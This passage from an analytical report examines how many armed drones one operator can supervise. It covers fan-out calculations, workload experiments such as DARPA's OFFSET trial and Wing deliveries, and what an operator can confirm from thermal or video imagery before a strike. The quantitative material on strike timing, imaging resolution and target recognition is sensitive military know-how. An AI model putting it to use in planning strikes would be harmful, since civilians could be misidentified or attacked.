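Lasar's Group assigns each pilot at most five aircraft. That limit looks well within the estimates in the first row, but it exceeds two of the three in the last row.

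### Faults, switching and unequal tasks

Besides arrivals, a planner can't schedule problems such as an aircraft losing its satellite link or drifting off course while the pilot is examining another aircraft's target. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, seven unexpected events forced operators to change their plans in the easier session, and 13 did in the harder one. Both the queues and the unnoticed waits grew significantly with the number of events.

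Switching between aircraft also takes time. Olsen and Wood divide an interaction into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling its goals and situation, working out what to do, and giving the command. They expected choosing and recalling to take longer as the number of robots grows, but the formula treats interaction time as fixed. Crandall and colleagues add that a robot's performance may keep falling while the operator catches up. If we assume that a bomber pilot needs two minutes to recall the next aircraft's target and what reconnaissance saw there, a three-minute strike takes five minutes, and fan-out drops from 17.7 to 11. Cummings and Mitchell could tell from mouse clicks which aircraft a participant was dealing with, but not when the participant had understood that aircraft's situation.

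When the aircraft differ from one another, Crandall and colleagues check whether each one's neglect time is long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. Four bombers that need ten minutes each can occupy the operator for 40 minutes in a row, so a scout whose camera needs adjusting every 15 minutes fails this test unless the operator interrupts a target confirmation. Swarmer's typical mission uses this kind of mixed team.

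Neglect time depends partly on the operator's judgment. Olsen and Wood first measured it by letting a robot run until it got stuck, but this consistently overestimated how long people actually left robots alone. Users saw trouble ahead and stepped in early, or did not trust the robot with small problems. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces neglect time with separate measures of how long the robot can manage by itself and how long its operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets the upper bound on fan-out, the number of robots one operator can supervise. The further the operator's estimate is from that ability, the further the actual number falls below the bound. The paper also reports a test in which the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out.

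A mistrustful pilot might check each bomber five times during the flight, for one minute each time. Each aircraft would then take eight minutes of the pilot's time in every 53 instead of three, and fan-out would fall from 17.7 to 6.6. An overconfident pilot checks too rarely and discovers too late that an aircraft needed help.

### Staggered arrivals and a second reviewer

Launching the aircraft at intervals can prevent a queue, and Ukraine's new cargo system already staggers its launches. If five bombers arrive ten minutes apart and each strike takes ten minutes, none has to wait. But the pilot then works for 50 minutes without a break, and any delay at one target holds up every aircraft behind it. Keeping the pilot busy no more than 70% of the time would mean an arrival about every 14 minutes, so the raid would last more than an hour. Commanders may not accept that when a target is moving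 or when they want several strikes at once.

Staggering strikes also gives the operator another job. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, participants could ask to delay a strike to spread out their work, but the simulated superior could refuse, and a delay usually changed when the aircraft reached its later targets. One version of the software highlighted busy periods in advance and recommended changes. People who used it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked aircraft in trouble, and their queues in the harder sessions were longer than those of people with a plain timeline. A schedule made before take-off would avoid some of this. *Reverse to Advance* also proposes staggering but states that its experiments did not measure the benefit.

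A second reviewer can either shorten the queue or provide a second opinion on each target. If five bombers arrive together and each target needs ten minutes, dividing the targets between two people cuts the last aircraft's wait from 40 minutes to 20. If both people examine every target together, it still waits 40. If the second person starts only after the first has finished, each aircraft must also stay at its target twice as long. Dividing the targets raises the crew to two people for five aircraft, which gives up part of the saving one-to-many control was meant to bring.

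### Why confirmation becomes the bottleneck

When a pilot flies a bomber by hand for the whole sortie, neglect time is zero and fan-out is 1. In the example, automating the flight out and back moves 50 minutes from interaction time to neglect time and raises fan-out to 17.7. Suppose the pilot spends two of the remaining three minutes lining up the aircraft and one judging the target. Software that lines up the aircraft would raise fan-out to 51. Better flying software could not raise it further, because the pilot's only remaining task would be judging the target.

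At that point, taking two minutes over a target instead of one cuts fan-out from 51 aircraft to 26. When a strike took ten minutes of the operator's time, an eleventh minute would have reduced fan-out by only about half an aircraft. Better flight automation therefore gives commanders who want more aircraft per operator a stronger reason to shorten the time spent examining each target.

Ukrainian developers have automated much of the flying. In Фокус's *Тотальна війна дронів*, Mykyta Rozhkov of the drone maker Frontline Robotics describes a reconnaissance drone that flies to an area and returns at practically the press of a button. The same article reports that an operator still makes the final decision on the target and the strike. Serhii Kupriienko of Swarmer told Delo.ua, in *Сергей Куприенко из Swarmer объяснил, как один человек может управлять роем*, that a person still decides whether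 to strike, although the software already reaches decisions much faster than people do.

Kupriienko sees a different obstacle to larger groups, the physical work of preparing the drones. He may well be right about today's operations, where ground crews are small. But an army can remove that obstacle by hiring more technicians, without changing the number of aircraft per operator. Hiring more reviewers to remove the confirmation bottleneck brings the number of aircraft per person who judges targets back down.

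The formula can also be used to check any claimed ratio of aircraft to operators. With N aircraft and evenly spaced arrivals, the operator has at most NT / (N − 1) minutes for each. If NT, the time an aircraft flies unattended, is 50 minutes, the operator has 12.5 minutes per strike with five aircraft, 5.6 minutes with ten, about two minutes with 25, and about 30 seconds with 100. That time has to cover switching, searching, confirming and releasing.

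Commanders can get round this limit as Swarmer's users do, by letting one judgement cover a whole group. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found that people need to control robots in groups to handle large numbers, but then see less of what each robot is doing and have less control over it.

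## What have experiments with one operator and many vehicles found?

In experiments, one person has supervised from two to more than a hundred vehicles. The largest numbers come from tests in which software did almost all the work and the operator chose plans for whole groups. When operators had to track vehicles individually, their performance declined at somewhere between five and 16 vehicles. Very few experiments have asked operators to do a bomber pilot's job, which is to study the picture from one aircraft, decide whether it shows the right target, and then do the same for the next aircraft.

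### Early simulations

Early experiments used few vehicles. In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity...*, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had operators guide one, two or four simulated aircraft to their targets, release a payload and bring the aircraft back. They compared manual control, software that waited for the operator's consent, and software that acted unless the operator objected. Operators did best when the software waited for consent, the in-the-loop arrangement.

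Dixon, Wickens and Chang (2005), in *Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, studied work closer to a bomber pilot's, because their participants had to search for targets. Thirty-six licensed pilots flew simulated military missions with one drone and with two while watching for technical faults. Automatic sound alerts helped them notice faults and complete the mission. Only an autopilot also helped them find targets, presumably because they no longer had to steer while searching. The study did not test more than two drones.

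*Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007) describes the best-known early experiment, in which 42 US Navy personnel monitored 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight and redirected them when urgent new targets appeared. They also had other tasks to do. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and on situational awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Air traffic controllers show a similar decline when they handle 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11.

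Performance fell markedly once participants were busy more than about 70% of the time, the same ceiling used in fan-out estimates. But the task was much simpler than confirming a bombing target. Participants had to work out which missile could best reach a new target, but did not have to judge from a picture whether the target was genuine.

*Cognitive Limits on Simultaneous Control of Multiple Unmanned Spacecraft*, a later review in a US defence intelligence series, also gives different limits for different tasks. Drawing on research into air traffic control and remote piloting, it puts the limit at 16 craft when the operator only chooses destinations, seven for moderately complex piloting or missions, and four for a complex mix of different craft. It is a secondary source, and its numbers may partly repeat the studies above.

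### One commander and a hundred robots

Many claims that one person can control a hundred robots are based on a trial held in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. It was the last exercise of DARPA's Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme, in which competing teams developed swarms for missions in cities. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can.

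Their team's "swarm commander" worked in a room with no view of the vehicles. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town with icons for small quadcopters and ground rovers. A mission began with a search of the buildings for information, which the commander then used to find and secure a high-value target. Shifts lasted from one to three and a half hours. The two people who took turns as commander had both helped develop the system since 2017 and used it for several hours a week, so the trial shows what experts could do with it.

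On most of the measured shifts, the total of 100 included simulated vehicles, which the commander directed in the same way as real ones. On the day important visitors came to watch, the commander deployed 74 real vehicles in the first 35 minutes, and the number reached 103 only after the team added 30 simulated ones. The largest real fleet on a measured shift had 140 vehicles, and two commanders shared it.

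### How often the commander was overloaded

Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and a meter recorded the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software turned these readings into scores for mental effort, listening, speaking and physical effort, added a score for visual effort, and put the total on a scale from 0 to 100. A total of 60 or more counted as overload.

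The visual effort score was the weakest part. Nobody could wear the eye tracker under the headset, so Adams and colleagues used an average from a model of one person supervising one large drone. That average could not rise when the commander had more to look at. The noise meter also failed repeatedly, and the team replaced the bad readings with estimates.

Of 12,181 usable workload scores from 12 shifts, 377 were in the overload range, which is about 3%, or roughly half an hour in total. Overload occurred on eight of the shifts, and the longest continuous period lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. The commanders rated their own workload at 33 out of 100 on average, while the sensors' average was 47.

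The visitors' day was the hardest. The commander had orders to launch all 91 real vehicles at once and keep as many as possible moving. In the 35 minutes before the visitors left, 16% of the scores were in the overload range, compared with under 5% afterwards. The day's highest score, 70, came seven minutes into the shift. Some of those high scores probably reflect nerves. The commander gave the maximum stress rating 15 minutes before the start, and stress raises heart rate and breathing, which the software can misclassify as physical effort.

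Most of the peaks had an identifiable cause:

- **Traffic jams.** Vehicles blocked one another after a mass launch, and the commander wrote new orders to free them instead of waiting for the software to sort it out.
- **Uncertainty about the fleet.** The commander had to work out which vehicles were stuck, which had finished, and which ones simulated enemies had knocked out.
- **Choosing vehicles by hand.** When the commanders couldn't trust the software to pick suitable vehicles, they had to find and select each one. One commander described feeling "red lined" by this work, because choosing a real drone instead of a simulated one could endanger people in the launch area.
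- **Technical failure.** During the longest spell of overload, the radio network was failing and the commander was trying to get orders through to just 30 simulated vehicles.

The worst moments therefore had little to do with the number of vehicles. A commander with 30 simulated vehicles and a broken system was overloaded for longer than a commander with 91 real vehicles and a working system. Another time, position reports arrived at least half a minute late, but the team kept giving orders. "We were flying blind," a commander said. A bomber pilot with delayed information would face the same problem with live munitions.

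### Did the commander confirm targets?

The commanders mostly chose preset plans and did not confirm individual targets from images. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams, a professor there, compares the commander to an American football quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments. On the visitors' day, the opening plan contained eight orders, such as surveying a building, and each sent out several vehicles. The commander could also write new orders in response to what the swarm found.

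Recognising targets was easy in the exercise because DARPA had put up printed square codes to represent civilians, enemies, explosives and the high-value target. A vehicle's camera read the code, software looked up its meaning, and an icon appeared on the commander's display. In a war, people do not carry such codes, and telling civilians from soldiers is the hard part of a strike decision.

The team had tried live video in earlier exercises, but poor image quality, limited bandwidth and lost connections made it "not very useful" outdoors, and vehicles inside buildings had no connection. Adams and colleagues expect that even a few video feeds would add to the commander's workload, and that software that sometimes misidentified objects could add more. Live video is the feature that would make the trial most relevant to bombing, but they expect it to reduce the number of vehicles a commander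 can handle.

The single commander also had a crew, whose members watched for safety hazards, changed batteries and ran the software that passed on orders. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), another paper from the programme, describes a team with five separate roles. The commander plans the mission but never gives the swarm direct orders, which is a separate operator's job. An engineer looks after the swarm's condition, and an operations officer may lead a ground crew.

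When a second commander joined and the two split the town between them, one said the work became easier. The other felt busier, because they had to tell each other their plans and work out whose order had caused a movement near the boundary. Adams told The Corvallis Advocate's *OSU Research* that the work was a first step towards getting more data and did not show that "everything is OK".

### Ninety delivery drones

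Adams later tested professional pilots at Wing, a drone delivery company. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024), six pilots each supervised simulated deliveries around Dallas in two one-hour sessions. They had about 30 drones in the air in the first session and an average of 76, with a maximum of 96, in the second. In each session, one crewed aircraft came close, then two did at about the same time, and finally the weather turned bad.

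The extra drones made almost no difference to workload. The average score was about 29 out of 100 in both sessions, and no pilot came near the overload threshold of 60. The researchers had also modelled the job with IMPRINT Pro, a program that simulates an operator's tasks and adds up the effort they require. It predicted average scores of 78 with the smaller fleet and 92 with the larger. The 2011 simulation of Predator pilots used the same program, so its high scores may be exaggerated too. However, working Predator pilots had checked that model, and their job was much more demanding than this one.

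Adams and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that these "debunk the traditional theory" that more aircraft make a pilot perform worse. Wing's drones accept orders, fly and avoid trouble by themselves, so the pilot does not direct them individually and mainly decides whether to stop further departures. Pilots can also order drones to land, but the experiment left that out. The pilots in the experiment spent most of their time looking at a map of other aircraft, and that job is much the same with 30 drones in the air as with 90. All six pilots also had the larger fleet in their second session, so practice may have hidden some of the additional load.

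Pilots scored between 93% and 96% for situational awareness, but the questions were often easy. In quiet periods, they could get one of the three regular questions right by naming any aircraft on the map. The other two asked whether they expected to change anything, and the right answer was nearly always "no".

The weather change was a better test, because pilots had to notice a new line of text and pause deliveries. In the first session, four of the six had not done so when they were asked a question about two minutes later, and three still had not after another three and a half minutes. Only one made the same mistake in the second session. The researchers attribute the improvement to learning and to differences in the briefings. The pilots had very little to do at that moment and missed the change because they were looking elsewhere, not because they were overloaded. Participants in Cummings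 and Mitchell's simulated bombing missions overlooked aircraft in the same way.

### Five, ten and fifteen drones

Xu and colleagues, who estimated a fan-out of 10.6 drones for building inspections, tested how well people could keep up. Six experienced pilots supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones in separate seven-minute missions, using a headset that showed a miniature model of the city. The drones flew themselves, and the pilots stepped in when a drone lost its GPS signal, came too close to something, or needed a new route. Three times in each mission, the simulation froze, the display disappeared, and the pilot answered questions about what was happening.

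| Measure | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' condition (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload, as rated by the pilots (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Inspection points covered by the whole fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |

Pilots kept a fair idea of how the mission was going, but they lost track of individual drones. Most of this decline came between five and ten drones. The exact point of decline is uncertain because there were so few participants and they differed widely.

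The fleet's total output kept rising as the pilots' awareness declined. (The last row multiplies the average per drone by the number of drones.) A manager who looked only at total output would choose 15 drones and miss the pilots' weaker grasp of what each one was doing. That may be acceptable for building inspections, but it would be dangerous for bombers, because the pilot has to know which aircraft is over which building. The drop in output per drone may not be the pilots' fault. There were only 532 points to inspect, so 15 drones may have been running out of work.

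With five drones, the pilots planned routes and improved on the software's choices, but with 15 they mostly reacted to alarms. One licensed pilot thought five would be comfortable in real life and ten would be "pushing it", and would fly 15 only in a simulator. Two of the amateurs preferred 15 because the larger fleet covered more ground. Xu and colleagues caution that their results come from short, carefully planned inspections and may not apply to military missions.

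### Following several events at once

Watching several video feeds is hard even for people who have nothing to control. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021), 26 students taking a course on drone software watched recordings of simulated search missions. The screen showed a map, video from several drones, and short explanations of what each drone had detected and why it had changed course. In one recording, the software mistook a ball for a person and began to follow it.

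When several events happened together, 83% of the students could not understand or check all of them. The exercise was meant to improve a design and was not a controlled experiment, and the students had less practice than military crews. But it resembles target confirmation more than the much larger OFFSET trial does, because the students had to compare the software's account with the picture. The extra explanations added to the difficulty because the students had to read them while the video continued. The researchers then showed full explanations only when the software had low confidence in its decision. This reduces reading but gives the operator less information about mistakes the software makes with high confidence.

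Switching attention between vehicles or tasks also makes an operator's work harder. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey of earlier research, explains that information about one task can interfere with another. The OFFSET commanders noticed this when colleagues spoke to them, because they had to work out what the person wanted and then reorient themselves in the virtual town. In the inspection experiment, a pilot with many drones repeatedly went through a mental checklist of the spread of the drones, the finished surfaces, the alarms and the batteries. A bomber pilot who works this way may return to a target having forgotten why it looked suspicious or why it looked like the wrong target.

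### Long watches, fatigue and strain

Too little work is also a problem. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018), another survey, notes that people with very little to do become less alert and lose touch with what the system is doing. Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues studied this in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), using a four-hour simulation in which the operator had to act only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted almost half the time.

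The second-best participant was distracted for almost a third of the session but looked back at the screen regularly, and scored only 1% below the best. Regular glances may be enough when the system needs an occasional correction, but are less likely to be when an operator has to remember who went into a house an hour ago.

Pilots who supervise several bombers may have too little to do during the long flights out and then have to make several decisions within minutes. Reaper crews already experience such sudden changes in workload.

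Fatigue builds up even on short shifts. On the OFFSET visitors' day, the commander's self-rated fatigue rose from 18 to 67 out of 100 in two hours. The commander said that shifts of more than three hours caused considerable physical tiredness, mostly from standing, but did not feel that overload had harmed the work. Conditions were also unusually tiring, as the team spent an average of 13.5 hours a day at the site, seven days a week.

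The best evidence on the psychological strain of real strikes comes from surveys of American crews. Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues surveyed 1,084 operators for *An Analysis of Post-Traumatic Stress Symptoms in United States Air Force Drone Operators* (2014). Of these, 4.3% reported symptoms that fitted a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 10–18% of military personnel returning from deployment. The rate in the operators' medical records was lower still, at less than 1%, and operators may under-report symptoms if they fear losing their flying status.

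*Mental Health Diagnoses and Counseling Among Pilots of Remotely Piloted Aircraft in the United States Air Force* (Otto and Webber, 2013) compared the medical records of drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft. The two groups had similar rates of diagnosis and counseling after adjustment for differences such as age and earlier mental health problems. In Air Force surveys, crews mostly blamed their stress on long hours, rotating shifts and staff shortages, and less often on what they saw on screen.

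One-to-many control could ease the shortage of pilots and so reduce one major source of stress. But each pilot might also take part in more strikes per shift, see more of the results, and have less time between strikes. The American surveys don't show which effect would be stronger, because the crews surveyed normally flew one aircraft at a time.

### Why the numbers differ so much

The experiments measured different jobs, and the number of vehicles rises as the operator has less to decide about each one.

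| Test | Vehicles per operator | What the operator did | Did the operator judge targets from images? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues' simulation | 1 or 2 | Navigated, searched for targets, watched for faults | Yes | Autopilot helped the search |
| Student exercise | Several, watching only | Followed and checked events on video | Partly, by checking what the software had detected | 83% could not follow all simultaneous events |
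| Inspection drones | 5, 10 and 15 | Rescued and rerouted individual drones | No | Awareness of the drones fell between 5 and 10 |
| Tomahawk simulation | 8, 12 and 16 | Redirected missiles to new targets | No | Performance fell at 16 |
| Wing delivery drones | About 30 and 76 | Watched the airspace and paused departures | No | No rise in average workload |
| OFFSET | Around 100, some simulated | Chose plans and gave orders to groups | No, software read printed codes | Overload about 3% of the time |

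An order to a group takes roughly the same effort whether the group has five members or 50. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* cites experiments in which operators gave about the same number of instructions to swarms of different sizes, and their workload hardly changed. In the OFFSET trial, the commander prepared one order that was meant to send out nearly 60 vehicles. Supervising five bombers can be harder than this if it requires more decisions.

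If the commander on the visitors' day had needed one minute to confirm a separate target for each of the 81 quadcopters, the last would have waited 80 minutes, but their batteries lasted only 10 to 20. At that pace, one person could have confirmed targets for at most about 20 quadcopters before the first batteries ran out, even with no pauses or problems. If each check had taken ten minutes, there would have been time for only one or two.

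The smaller tests are therefore the fairest comparison for a pilot with five bombers and five separate targets, but even they leave out the most important measurement, which is how many wrong strikes operators approve as the number of aircraft rises. A more useful experiment would give trained crews live or recorded video from one, three and five aircraft, include targets that look right but are wrong, and count the wrong strikes approved at each number. Workload scores can't replace that count, because an operator who approves a target after a quick glance may feel comfortable.

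## What can an operator confirm from an image?

An operator can usually tell from an image that something is there, often what kind of object it is, and sometimes its specific type. It is much harder to tell whether a crew may lawfully attack it, because that often depends on facts the image does not show. Even the easier judgements become unreliable when the object covers only a few pixels or minutes pass between the image and the strike.

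### Four different judgements

A thermal camera, which shows differences in temperature, may pick up a pale shape on a road at night. Detection means noticing that the shape is an object of interest rather than a warm rock. Recognition means placing it in a class, such as truck or tank. Identification means naming the type, such as a T-72 tank rather than a T-90. For a human figure, recognition means seeing that it is a person, and identification means knowing who it is.

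The operator then has to judge whether the crew may attack the object. The law protects civilians, as well as soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A truck looks the same whether it carries shells or bread. When the Nemesis crew bombed the mansion in the occupied town, the night picture could show that the drone had reached the right roof, but not that a command post was underneath, which the regiment had inferred from earlier daytime footage.

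Cameras also miss legally important facts. Krebs (2023), in *Above the law*, points out that infrared cameras can work in the dark but do not record colour, which matters because armies mark medical facilities with a red cross. Many strikes hit buildings or take place at night, which makes it difficult to tell whether people are in the area.

### The Johnson criteria

The usual way to estimate how much an observer can make out goes back to John Johnson, a scientist at the US Army's night-vision laboratory. In 1957 and 1958 he had volunteers look at scale models of military targets through night-vision equipment, and expressed the results in line pairs. A line pair is one dark bar next to one bright bar, and the more pairs a viewer can distinguish across the target's smallest dimension, the sharper the picture. *Birth and evolution of visionics* (Wiseman, 1992) describes how this linked the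 physical properties of a device to what people could see through it.

Sjaardema, Smith and Birch (2015), in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, give the number of line pairs at which a group of observers has a 50% chance of success:

- **Detection:** 1.0
- **Recognition:** 4.0
- **Identification:** 6.4

An observer with 6.4 line pairs is as likely to fail to identify the target as to succeed. The margins are wide, at plus or minus 1.5 line pairs for identification. The numbers began as a rough guide for one branch of the Army, and Johnson knew they would change with the viewing angle and the equipment.

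A formula that Lawson and Johnson published in 1974 gives the chance of success for other numbers of line pairs. If r is the number of line pairs on the target divided by the 50% threshold, then

chance of success = r^E / (1 + r^E), where E = 2.7 + 0.7r

At the threshold, r is 1 and the chance is 50%. With twice as many line pairs the chance is 94%, and with half as many it is 11%. These figures assume the observer has unlimited time to look.

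### A worked example at 300 metres

At 300 metres, a thermal camera 640 pixels wide with a 20-degree field of view covers a width of 2 × 300 × tan(10°) = 106 metres, or about 0.17 metres per pixel. A line pair needs at least two pixels, one dark and one bright. A vehicle 2.3 metres wide therefore spans about 14 pixels, or 7 line pairs, while a person half a metre wide spans 3 pixels, or 1.5 line pairs.

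| Object | Line pairs | Chance of detection | Chance of recognition | Chance of identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, 2.3 m wide | 7 | Over 99% | 90% | 57% |
| Person, 0.5 m wide | 1.5 | 83% | 5% | 2% |

The operator could usually tell whether the vehicle was a truck or a tank, but would name the type correctly only a little more than half the time. The operator would probably notice the person but could tell almost nothing else about them. The second row is only approximate because the thresholds come from military vehicles, and a person walking upright is easier to recognise than their width suggests.

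Each pixel in this picture covers 17 centimetres, and a rifle is only a few centimetres across, so an operator could not tell from it whether a person was holding a rifle or a shovel. *Drone, Inc*, a report on American drones by the campaign group CorpWatch, quotes the same worry about a pixelated video feed: "what if it's a shovel, and not a weapon?"

Two pixels per line pair is also the best case. Erickson estimated in 1978 that his display system needed three scan lines per line pair. If the thermal camera needed three pixels per line pair, the vehicle would span 4.6 line pairs, and the chance of naming its type would fall to 26%.

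Later models refined Johnson's thresholds. ACQUIRE, which the US Army adopted in the 1990s, accounts for both dimensions of the target and sets the thresholds for a 50% chance of success at 0.75 line pairs for detection, 3 for recognition within a class of similar objects and 6 for identification. According to Sjaardema and colleagues, even the newer models mostly ignore differences between observers. In a 1969 experiment on recognising letters and symbols, individual scores ranged from 50% to 97%.

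### What makes the picture worse

A cluttered background can hide an object that would be obvious on an empty field. Researchers in 1983 found that a 50% chance of detection required 0.5 line pairs in a simple scene and 2.5 in a cluttered one. For the person in the example, the formula gives a detection probability of over 99% in the simple scene and 17% in the cluttered one.

Thermal cameras work at night because they don't need light, but they do need a difference in temperature. Sjaardema and colleagues give a detection threshold for moderately cluttered scenes:

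threshold in line pairs = 6 / ΔT² + 0.75

ΔT, the contrast in degrees, combines the average temperature difference between target and background with the temperature variation across the target. The threshold is about 1.1 line pairs at 4 degrees, 2.25 at 2 degrees and 6.75 at 1 degree. A person imaged at 1.5 line pairs who stands out well on a cold night may therefore be almost invisible when the ground is nearly as warm as their body.

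The viewing angle determines which parts of an object the operator can see. A camera looking straight down shows roofs, heads and shoulders, but not the side view that most people know. Observers in a 1970 study had to see particular features, such as the engine intakes of an F-100 fighter, to name an aircraft correctly. Even a high-resolution image can therefore lack the features an operator needs to identify an object.

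A drone compresses its video to fit it through a limited radio link, which removes fine detail and blurs the picture. Blur reduces the number of line pairs a viewer can distinguish, even if the pixel count stays the same. Processing the picture afterwards may not help much. In a 2008 study, software that increased the contrast did not significantly improve recognition, possibly because the critical features were never clear in the original image.

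Zooming in adds detail, but the operator sees less of the surroundings. To put four line pairs on the person at 300 metres, the camera would need a field of view of less than 8 degrees. The picture would then be 40 metres wide instead of 106, and would cover about a seventh of the area. Someone 30 metres from the target, easily visible in the wide picture, would be outside the narrow one. Krebs warns that what lies outside the frame becomes "secondary and unseen", and that decision-makers often don't realise that anything is missing.

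A decoy with the right shape can pass as a tank at any number of line pairs, so more detail may not expose it. In a US exercise in late 2020, soldiers and Marines used satellite images and an algorithm to find a tank that was in fact inflatable, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. To detect the deception, an operator needs other evidence, such as tracks in the mud, heat from an engine, or a report that the vehicle has moved.

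### How well people recognise what a drone films

People do badly when they have to recognise someone in footage from a small drone. For *Person identification from aerial footage by a remote-controlled drone* (2017), Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues filmed a football match at a British university from a height of at most 15 metres. They showed 40 students a good portrait beside three drone images and asked whether the portrait and the drone images showed the same person. The students were right 43% of the time when they did, which is worse than guessing, and 70% of the time when they did not.

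Knowing the players helped, but identification was still unreliable. From drone images, ten members of the same football group correctly named 36% of the players whose portraits they recognised, and gave the wrong name for 27%. In another test, 30 people who didn't know the players judged their sex, race and age from drone images. They got the sex right 63% of the time, although all the players were men, and the age to within a ten-year band 27% of the time. Another 30 people, who saw portraits, got the sex right 99% of the time and the age 46% of the time.

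These viewers were not trained analysts and could not zoom in. Military crews may well do better with better cameras. But the drone flew much lower than most bombers do, over a plain green field in daylight, and the viewers could look at the images for as long as they wanted.

An operator estimating how many people a bomb might hit has to count them, and even that is difficult. *ThermEval* (2026) compared human annotators with AI models that answer questions about images. The annotators' counts were wrong by an average of 1.73 people on one set of thermal images and 0.3 on an easier set. InternVL, one of the better models, was wrong by 2.93 and 0.48. Both the annotators and the models made most of their mistakes when images were crowded or people's heat signatures overlapped. The images did not come from drones, and people look even smaller in drone images.

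### What video adds

Movement makes an object easier to notice, so analysts traditionally require only two-thirds as many line pairs for a moving target as for a still one. Video can also show what people are doing, such as whether a group is loading crates or carrying a wounded person.

A few seconds of video may not help much with identifying people. Bindemann and colleagues showed ten-second clips to 16 members of the football group. They named 33% of the players they knew, about the same as a different group shown stills from the same camera, but gave a wrong name for only 9%, compared with 26% for the stills. The comparison is rough because the groups were different people, but the video seems to have made viewers more willing to admit that they did not know. Seven of the 16 appeared in the footage, and only three of those recognised themselves.

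An operator who has watched a house all day may know that children live there, which no single image would show. But long observation does not guarantee a correct judgement. A US strike in Kabul in 2021 killed ten civilians after the military had collected eight hours of drone video. People tend to interpret new information to fit what they already believe, so a mistaken operator can grow more confident with each extra hour.

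Video can also distract operators from other information. Krebs describes an experiment in which people made decisions in a simulated emergency using aerial video, text and spoken messages. Nearly all of them missed important changes that were reported in the text or spoken messages but not visible in the video. A bomber pilot might similarly miss a radio message that a friendly patrol has entered the village.

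### What the operator misses when switching between feeds

An operator who supervises several aircraft sees each video as a series of short clips. Suppose the operator switches between five feeds and watches each for 30 seconds, so that each one gets a look every 150 seconds. If a child crosses a yard in 20 seconds, the chance that the operator is watching that feed for at least part of the crossing is

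(30 + 20) / 150 = 33%

The chance is 56% with three feeds and 100% with one. These are upper limits, because the operator may look at the right screen and still not notice the child.

Short looks also reduce the chance of finding something that stays in view. In the models that Sjaardema and colleagues describe, the chance of detection rises quickly at first and then levels off:

chance after t seconds = final chance × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

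Here τ is the average time an observer takes to find the target. If τ is ten seconds, a ten-second look gives 63% of the chance of finding the target that unlimited time would give. For the person in the worked example, the chance would fall from 83% to about 52%.

Software can select what the operator looks at. In the simulated reconnaissance mission described in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, a participant had live video from four drones on one screen, and a map and a list of what the software had found on the other. The participant classified each item as friendly, neutral or enemy. The list saves the operator from searching, but an operator who works mainly from it sees isolated moments and misses the events that led up to them.

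### How a confirmation goes stale

An operator's confirmation applies to the target as it was when the camera recorded it. If a scout drone takes the picture and a bomber drone drops the bomb, as in Swarmer's system, the situation may change in between. *Drone Swarms Go to War* reports that Swarmer's operator can send commands only once a minute, because the system keeps radio traffic low to avoid enemy interference.

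A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 84 metres in a minute. In the worked example, someone at the centre of the picture would have left it after 38 seconds. When the Nemesis crew chased the Russian tank, changing the munitions and flying there would have taken at least 17 minutes, long enough for a tank driving at 20 km/h to cover almost 6 km.

An operator's confirmation that this is the right house may remain valid for days, but the judgement that nobody else is there becomes doubtful within minutes because people come and go. If someone arrives at random about once every ten minutes, the chance that at least one person has arrived after t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/10), which is about 10% after one minute, 39% after five and 82% after 17.

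The second aircraft also has to find the same object again. It may arrive from another direction or carry a different camera, and two similar trucks on the same road are easy to confuse. Checking the target again through the bomber's own camera reduces both problems, if a person sees the picture in time to stop the drop. Pilots at Lasar's Group connect to each bomber before it strikes, so they can make that check. Swarmer's software decides when each bomber attacks, so more depends on how old the scout's picture is.

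### How accurately software recognises people and vehicles

Software also detects small objects poorly. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of detection software on military footage from France and Norway. The models had been trained on civilian images and only had to find people and vehicles. On small objects filmed from the air, no model reached 10 out of 100 for average precision, a score that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms. Small objects were those under about 32 by 32 pixels, which would include both the person and the vehicle in the worked example.

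The test was strict, since a model could lose points for leaving a tank's gun barrel outside the box it drew. Training on military images would probably help, and Liezenga and colleagues call it crucial. But the models put tanks, buses and cars into a single "vehicle" class, so a person would still have had to judge whether a vehicle was a threat, even if a model had scored perfectly.

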